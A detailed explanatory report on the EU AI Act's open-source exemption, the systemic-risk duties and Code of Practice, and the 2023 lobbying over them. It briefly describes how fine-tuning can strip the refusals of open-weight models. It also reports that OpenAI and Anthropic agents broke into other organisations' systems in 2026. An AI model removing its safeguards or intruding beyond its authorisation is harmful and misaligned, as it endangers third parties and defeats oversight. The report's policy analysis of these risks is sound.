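# Open-weight models under the EU AI Act: the open-source exemption and the systemic-risk rules

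## Which open-source models does the AI Act exempt, and from what?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of its chapters regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into chatbots, coding tools and other products. Developers who release such a model under a free and open-source licence have less paperwork to do than developers of closed models, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model).

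A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence. An open-source model must also have a licence that leaves people free to use, change and share it. The exemption requires such a licence, which some of the best-known open-weight models, including Meta's Llama family, lack.

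The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough numerical test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because a model with one billion parameters typically needs about that much. Some models count without meeting this test, and others meet it but don't count, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Although the guidelines do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

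The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing them on the market, and the uploader is the provider, not the repository's host. A Chinese or American laboratory that offers its weights for download in Europe is therefore covered. The model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, which should exclude hobbyists. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is large.

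The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises all of these providers. The providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines a year later (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

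### The duties

Article 53(1) puts four duties on every provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online text of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give downstream developers, who build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template. Article 54 adds a fifth duty for providers outside the EU, which must appoint a representative in the Union before releasing the model there.

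The open-source exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), lifts three of the five.

| Duty | Model without the exemption | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
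| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties under Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The lawmakers gave two reasons for the exemption in recital 102 of the Act's preamble. The first is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that a provider who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already made it highly transparent, so a duty to document it would add little. This second reason supports lifting the two documentation duties better than it supports lifting the duty to appoint a representative. Publishing the weights doesn't provide the AI Office with a contact in Europe, so the case for lifting that duty has to rest on the wish to encourage open release.

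According to *Recital 104* of the AI Act, providers of exempt open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary because a model's weights reveal little about its training data. A person can run a model for months and still not know which books or websites it was trained on.

### The three conditions

The first condition is that the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission does not regard a licence as free and open-source if any of these rights is missing. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying, though the provider may verify users for safety reasons if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The provider must not use its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. People must be free to modify and distribute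 the model, but the licence may require them to credit the author or to release their own versions on the same terms.

The Commission names no licences, but its examples of disqualifying terms are enough to judge most of them. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences, qualify. Both permit any use, including commercial use, and require people who redistribute the model to do little more than keep the copyright notice and licence text. A licence that limits the model to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, because the Commission lists that restriction as disqualifying.

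Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also fails. It requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes extra licensing above a certain number of users, and it makes no exception for thresholds as high as Meta's, which very few firms reach.

The next condition is that the provider must not monetise the model. This condition has a weaker legal basis, because it comes from *Recital 103* in the preamble, which excludes AI components that their providers sell or otherwise monetise, while Article 53(2) does not mention payment. In its guidelines, the European Commission reads "monetise" broadly. A provider loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model free but charges companies, if it requires users to buy support to get access, or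 if it offers the model only on its own site and that site charges or shows paid advertisements. A provider can sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version, alongside its published weights without losing the exemption. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

Personal data can also count as a form of payment. Recital 103 allows a provider to use personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the Commission's guidelines allow it only for security. A provider that collected user data purely to fix compatibility faults would therefore satisfy the recital but could still lose the exemption under the guidelines. A court would have to decide which prevails.

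Finally, the provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means a developer needs to build it into a system. The provider does not have to publish the training data or the training code.

### How open is open enough?

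The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, does not allow open-source licences to restrict the fields in which software is used. Its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, also requires that people be able to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The European Commission generally expects the same freedom of use, but it lets licensors include specific safety terms restricting uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A model whose licence bars people from using it to develop weapons could therefore qualify for the exemption without meeting the OSI's definition.

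The guidelines are not quite consistent on this point, since another paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and share-alike terms. Some developers attach long lists of forbidden uses to their models, and it is hard to tell how long a list can be before the Commission finds it disproportionate.

The OSI also requires more disclosure than the EU does. Its AI definition requires the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself.

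This gap is one source of complaints about "open-washing", in which a company benefits from the open-source label but gives little back. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might sidestep the Act, lists several ways to open-wash. A firm can withhold parts of the technology or its documentation, put the model behind a sign-up form, or attach a restrictive licence. According to the study, firms can do this because the Act lacks a precise definition of "free and open-source licence". In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to training data nor a practical chance of replicating the model.

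The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address the complaint about licences fairly well, since a firm that forbids commercial use or charges for it no longer has a plausible claim to the exemption. Firms also gain only modestly from open-washing, because the exemption removes three administrative duties but keeps the two that concern training data. But inno3's objection still holds, because a company can release weights under Apache 2.0, keep its dataset and training code secret, and receive the whole exemption. Outsiders can learn something about the data from the public summary, but not enough to rebuild the model.

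Failing the licence test restores only the three lifted duties. It doesn't trigger the systemic-risk duties, which depend on how capable a model is, not on its licence. For example, the test excludes Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained with roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta must therefore document the model, inform downstream developers and have an EU representative by August 2027, but it owes none of the systemic-risk duties for it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is wrong to claim that most current open-weight models would face the full systemic-risk duties if the Commission adopted the OSI's definition.

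### Where the exemption ends

A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Open-source models above this threshold lose the exemption, so their providers must meet the three duties it would have lifted. Article 55 adds other duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

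Providers can estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they actually achieved. Outsiders rarely know those figures. They can use a formula that the European Commission also accepts for some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The factor of 6 arises because training on each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more in the backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust the weights.

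The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so P is the total number of parameters. Many recent open-weight models instead have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the network for each token. For these, P has to be the number of active parameters, because the Commission's general method counts the operations performed in training. The choice of P can determine whether a model exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each token. The formula gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the total and about 3.3 × 10^24 with the active parameters.

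| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × P × D | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3% below |

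DeepSeek-V4-Pro is harder to classify than the two models from 2024. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives figures that put the main training run just under the threshold, but the legal test covers all compute that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. After the main run, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one by training a single model to imitate them. Under the guidelines, a provider can leave out the compute that went into the "parent" models used in distillation, so much of the specialists' training may not count. The final model's own training does count, and only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of it would close the gap. The formula also omits the operations that relate tokens to one another, which grow with the length of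 the text, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens. The true total is probably above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission tolerates a 30% error in a provider's estimate, which is ten times the gap between the main run and the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because providers reserve computing capacity long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts and to keep tracking it afterwards. Providers must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it. They send the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

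With the notification, a provider can argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers it. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, supported by benchmark results. A provider cannot rely on safety measures it has taken or plans to take, because in the Commission's view a model with mitigations still poses the risks they address. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the systemic-risk duties end on the day the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

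The comparison with "the most advanced models" could help open-weight developers because the Commission does not tie it to a fixed level of capability. As the leading closed models improve, a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP looks less advanced by comparison. DeepSeek estimates in its report that V4-Pro trails the frontier by three to six months. It is uncertain whether a lag that short would persuade the Commission that V4-Pro is not among the most advanced models.

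A model below the compute threshold can still lose the exemption. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of registered users. The user count is a poor measure for open-weight models, because people who download and run a model themselves need not register with anyone. A provider must wait at least six months after designation to request a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to make a required notification, and can fine that provider.

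### What changed in 2026

The Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The contents it describes match the 2025 guidelines, so the 2026 dates look like a mistake rather than a sign of a new version.

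The compute threshold has come under more pressure. Independent experts who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models called for a higher one in July 2025, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, and an internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act that summer but did not change the threshold. It was still 10^25 in the European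 Commission's text of 27 July 2026, and no change has been reported since. Raising it would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro safely below the threshold but would not bring Llama 3.1 405B into the exemption, because Meta's licence does not qualify at any level of compute.

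## What must the developer of a systemic-risk open-weight model do?

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties on top of those in Articles 53 and 54. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause in the EU. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against theft and intrusion.

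The duties are the same for open and closed models, but open-weight providers have fewer ways to meet them. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block some users, and change the model or switch it off. It can do none of this with copies of an open-weight model that other people hold, so it has to take most of the available measures against the risks before it publishes the weights.

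The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues turn the four duties into ten commitments, which make up its chapter on safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The European Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and model access. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks that they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out.

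### The steps before release

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess the risks of its models, how much risk it will accept and who in the company is responsible. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

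The provider then identifies the model's risks. It must always consider four: helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues list several factors that can raise a risk, including how the provider releases the model and how easily others can remove its guardrails, both of which can make open-weight models riskier. For each risk, the provider describes how the harm could occur in different scenarios and estimates its probability and severity.

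Much of the evidence comes from model evaluations. Testers must draw out the model's full capabilities, and they must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse it. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model, so testers who only prompt the finished chatbot will underestimate the danger of an open-weight model. They must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and normally requires testing by independent outsiders too.

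The provider needs acceptance criteria to judge the results. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. For example, a model might reach a biological weapons tier if it can give substantial help to someone with no scientific training. The provider must justify its tiers and leave a safety margin in case the evaluations missed a capability or people find a way around the safeguards. Because each provider sets its own tiers, two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

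The provider may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

By the day of release, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains the provider's case for finding the risks acceptable, the conditions under which that case would fail, the evaluation results, and the limitations of the safeguards. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the provider's interpretation. The provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The provider doesn't have to wait for approval, so it can publish the weights before anyone at the AI Office has read the report. If officials then find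 a mistake in the report, copies of the weights will already be in circulation.

### What each duty can do after release

Evaluation remains mostly useful when a model's weights are open. Researchers can study a downloadable model without asking its developer, and under the Code, publishing the weights is one accepted way to give outside evaluators access. But the provider can't change copies already in circulation if a test reveals a danger after release, so it has to test beforehand for what others might later do to the model.

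OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, which has 117 billion parameters, to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI considered these findings when it decided to publish the weights.

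This was the right question to ask about an open-weight model, but the answer is the actual worst case only if no later attacker does better than OpenAI's staff did in 2025, which becomes less likely as fine-tuning methods improve. The comparison with other open models is weaker support for a release, because a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk. Under the Code, the provider must judge whether the model's own risks are acceptable, although it could try to build such a comparison into its criteria.

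Mitigation suffers more from publication, and how much depends on the measure.

| Measure in the Code | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Lasts, because every copy lacks the removed material |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Lasts until someone fine-tunes the refusals away |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Works only where the person running the model keeps the filters on |
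| Staged access, such as vetted users first | None, though it can delay publication while the provider learns more |
| Usage restrictions in the licence | Deter only people who respect the licence |
| Withdrawal or recall | Ends official downloads but leaves existing copies in use |

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents containing knowledge relevant to biological threats, which added less than 1% to the total compute. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By the researchers'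 measure, this was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after training.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, where a search engine could put it. The models were also small. The formula 6 × P × D gives about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each, less than 1/400 of the systemic-risk threshold. A far larger model might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary science left in its training data. Filtering is also less promising against cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge an attacker needs also makes a model good at programming.

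The Code requires providers to keep monitoring a model after release. A provider that also offers the model through its own service can examine how people use it there. To monitor copies run by others, it has to rely on sources such as user feedback, bug bounties, public forums, software repositories and known malware. The provider can learn from these sources that criminals have adopted a model, but it will not detect someone who runs the model privately.

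The duty to report serious incidents has the same weakness. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. An open-weight provider may learn this only from the news, or may never learn it. Under the Code, providers should check police and media reports and tell users and downstream developers where they can report incidents. The incident report should also explain the cause, including the inputs that led to the harm, to the best of the provider's knowledge, but an open-weight provider without logs may know little about it. The report can still alert the AI Office and help the developer make its next model safer.

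A signatory must protect unreleased weights against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The measures include encrypting the weights, restricting access to them and checking the backgrounds of staff. They help ensure that the provider decides whether the model becomes public. The commitment ends once the provider publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them. If the provider keeps back another version, such as one without refusal training, it arguably must keep protecting that version.

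### Two exemptions in the Code

A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. This is probably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

This exemption helps closed developers as much as open ones. Whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, all weaker models become exempt from the commitment, including those whose owners never meant to release them. The Code also doesn't specify which tasks count in the comparison, so it is unclear whether a model qualifies if it is worse than an open rival at most tasks but better at biology. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, so a careful provider would compare the dangerous capabilities one by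 one. The exemption applies only to the Code. Article 55 still requires adequate security for every systemic-risk model, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

The other exemption concerns external evaluation. A provider need not bring in outside testers for a given risk if "the model is a similarly safe or safer model" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The provider must know it well enough to make the comparison, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three tests:

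- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It has no other known difference that could materially increase the risk.

A provider can most easily use one of its own earlier models as the reference. A competitor's public weights aren't enough, because the provider needs all the information required for a full risk assessment, which may include details of the training data. An open-weight developer would also struggle to use a closed model, because the Code treats the release strategy as a possible source of risk. Publishing the weights could therefore be a material difference even if the two models were otherwise similar. Meta could more plausibly compare a new open-weight model with Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024.

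If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. This is reasonable for a closed model, which the provider can restrict in the meantime, but an open-weight provider could complete the missing evaluation, find a serious danger and be unable to recall the model.

A provider can also go without external evaluators if it searches early and finds no qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

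### When does someone who fine-tunes the model take on the duties?

People who download an open-weight model often modify it and publish the result. Such a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original provider modifies the model, the Commission regards the new version as the same model, and the provider's duties continue.

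For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that the model is dense, has 400 billion parameters and learned from 12.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3 × 10^25 by the formula 6 × P × D. A company then fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of legal documents, already a large dataset for this purpose. The compute is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 0.008% of the original compute, about 1/4,200 of the amount that would make the company a provider. To reach that threshold, the company would need to train on roughly 4.2 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used.

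If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A modifier that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the new version. The modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification.

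The Commission reasons that a change this large will probably alter the model's risks in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. It made the limit relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

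One objection is that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than teaching it a new field. In *Deep Ignorance*, even the longest attempts to restore a model's missing knowledge used only about 0.05% as many tokens as its original training. Someone who strips the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publishes the result will therefore normally have no obligations under Article 55.

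The Commission could answer that the original provider should have foreseen small modifications and tested for them, as the Code requires. This is fair if the provider tested well, but it leaves no one responsible for fixing a modified model that turns out to be worse than expected. However, the one-third compute figure is only indicative. The underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still pursue someone acting commercially who makes a dangerous modification with little compute.

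### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to add safeguards or recall a model, and impose fines. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, as Stan reported. A recall order against an open-weight provider would stop official downloads in the EU but would not affect copies people already have.

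The AI Office has few people to do this work. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use those powers at 36 people. Forkast later reported that the office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, including lawyers and technology specialists, with applications due by 8 September.

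The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Fewer may have had to answer questions about safety, because Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* links the figure of 30 to a separate set of requests about copyright. Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

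The Commission has publicly pressed OpenAI and Anthropic further, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. They also want it to check what providers tell it about their compute and evaluation results, since the strictest duties depend largely on providers' own declarations.

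As of early December 2026, no public report describes an AI Office investigation, evaluation or fine over an open-weight model, Chinese or otherwise. Chinese developers may be among the Asian companies that received requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients when she announced the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported that regulators worry about businesses adopting cheap Chinese models, but their concern is the risk to those businesses. The AI Office may still have dealt with open-weight providers privately, since the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and need not announce them.

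The transition period for models released before August 2025 runs until August 2027 and also covers some of the most obvious candidates, including Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission does not require providers to retrain these models where that would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in 2026, so it gets no delay. If its total compute is above 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek must already meet every obligation in Article 55, unless the Commission has accepted that the model poses no systemic risk.

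## Who lobbied over the open-source rules, and what did they get?

The Commission's original AI Act proposal of April 2021 would have regulated AI systems used for risky purposes, such as choosing whom to hire. It had no rules for the general-purpose models inside such systems, so a developer who only published a model needed no exemption. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed to regulate "general purpose AI systems" too, including open-source ones. The non-profit Open Future warned in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI* (2023) that this could deter people from developing open models.

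### Parliament's draft and the open-source reply

OpenAI released ChatGPT while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the Act, and many members then wanted rules for the underlying models, which they called foundation models. The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 exempted most free and open-source AI components but included the sentence "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models". Members passed the text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

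A new Article 28b set the same duties for open and closed models. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources for bias, run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep its documentation for ten years. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they had trained on.

It was unclear whether these duties covered someone who simply uploaded a model. Article 28b applied to open-source models on the market, but a recital stated that sharing AI components in open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. Open Future and Stability AI both pointed out the contradiction, Stability AI in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*.

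In July 2023 six organisations published a joint reply, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft; Hugging Face, the main repository for open AI models; the research groups EleutherAI and LAION; Creative Commons; and Open Future. They complained mainly that Parliament had written its rules with large companies in mind. EleutherAI had been a volunteer group with no legal entity for nearly three years, so it was unclear who would have kept its documents for the required ten years. Open projects often train on borrowed computers and cannot measure the energy used, and they rarely have staff who could run a quality management system.

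The six organisations also argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect it. A reporter investigating Lensa, an app that produced sexualised images of women, was able to trace the problem to specific training images because LAION had published the dataset. This is a good argument for publishing training data, which the final exemption does not require.

They made five requests.

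| Request in July 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" clearly | Recital 103 explains the term, but no article defines it |
| Impose no duties for developing open-source components together or sharing them in public repositories | Uploading a model can count as placing it on the market |
| Create an AI Office that works with the open-source community | The AI Office exists, as part of the Commission |
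| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | The research exemption excludes real-world testing |
| Set basic duties for all foundation models, and stricter ones only for those deployed commercially or above a threshold | Stricter duties apply only to systemic-risk models, and other open-source models have fewer duties than closed ones |

The last request matches the outcome best, although the Act is more generous in one respect. The six organisations accepted that every foundation model on the market should have technical documentation, data governance and a risk assessment, but the Act requires none of these from the provider of an exempt open-source model. On repositories, the organisations got less than they wanted. Their proposal may have influenced the final text, but the negotiators did not adopt it in full.

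### The campaign against rules for models

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), they were moving towards stricter duties for more powerful models when France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 under pressure from domestic AI companies.

According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November that opposed including any rules for foundation models in the Act. Developers would instead follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets on their models, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself.

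This argument works for a hiring tool because the company that sells the tool can test it for discrimination. It works less well for an open-weight model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The user can download the model and run it directly, so there may be no company in between to regulate.

The French start-up Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had lobbied for this position. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes how easily they reached senior politicians. Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the Commission's top official for digital policy, just over two months after the company was founded. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs, whom France's transparency authority had forbidden to lobby his former colleagues in government. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state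 secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobby papers, the company argued that the EU should regulate applications but not models, which became the German government's position.

Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, went to a dinner with President Macron that Mistral also attended. He later wrote that he had been able to say something one week and see the state announce something based on it the next.

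Taken together, this is good evidence that start-ups influenced their governments' policy on foundation models. It doesn't show that they won the open-source exemption, which Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention. Mistral stood to gain from an exemption, as it had released its first model under the Apache 2.0 licence that September. But it also shared commercial interests with closed developers. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

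Supporters of binding rules resisted the three governments. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that he did not want to leave the issue to later measures. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as a historic failure.

### The December 2023 compromise

After 36 hours of private talks, negotiators reached a deal in December. They kept binding rules for models, which the three governments had opposed, but dropped most of the duties in Article 28b. Only developers of systemic-risk models would have to assess and mitigate risks. Developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied. Open-source models below the systemic-risk level would be exempt from the documentation duties.

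Closed models also benefited from most of these cuts. For example, lawmakers dropped the quality management system requirement for all general-purpose models. Open-source groups had objected to it, but the governments' campaign against any rules for models is at least as likely to be why lawmakers dropped it.

It is also hard to say who secured the limit on the exemption. Safety researchers had reason to want it, because publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it safer. But the six open-source organisations had also proposed stricter duties above a threshold. The limit had little effect on open developers at first. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one system above the compute threshold, OpenAI's closed GPT-4. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B passed it that July.

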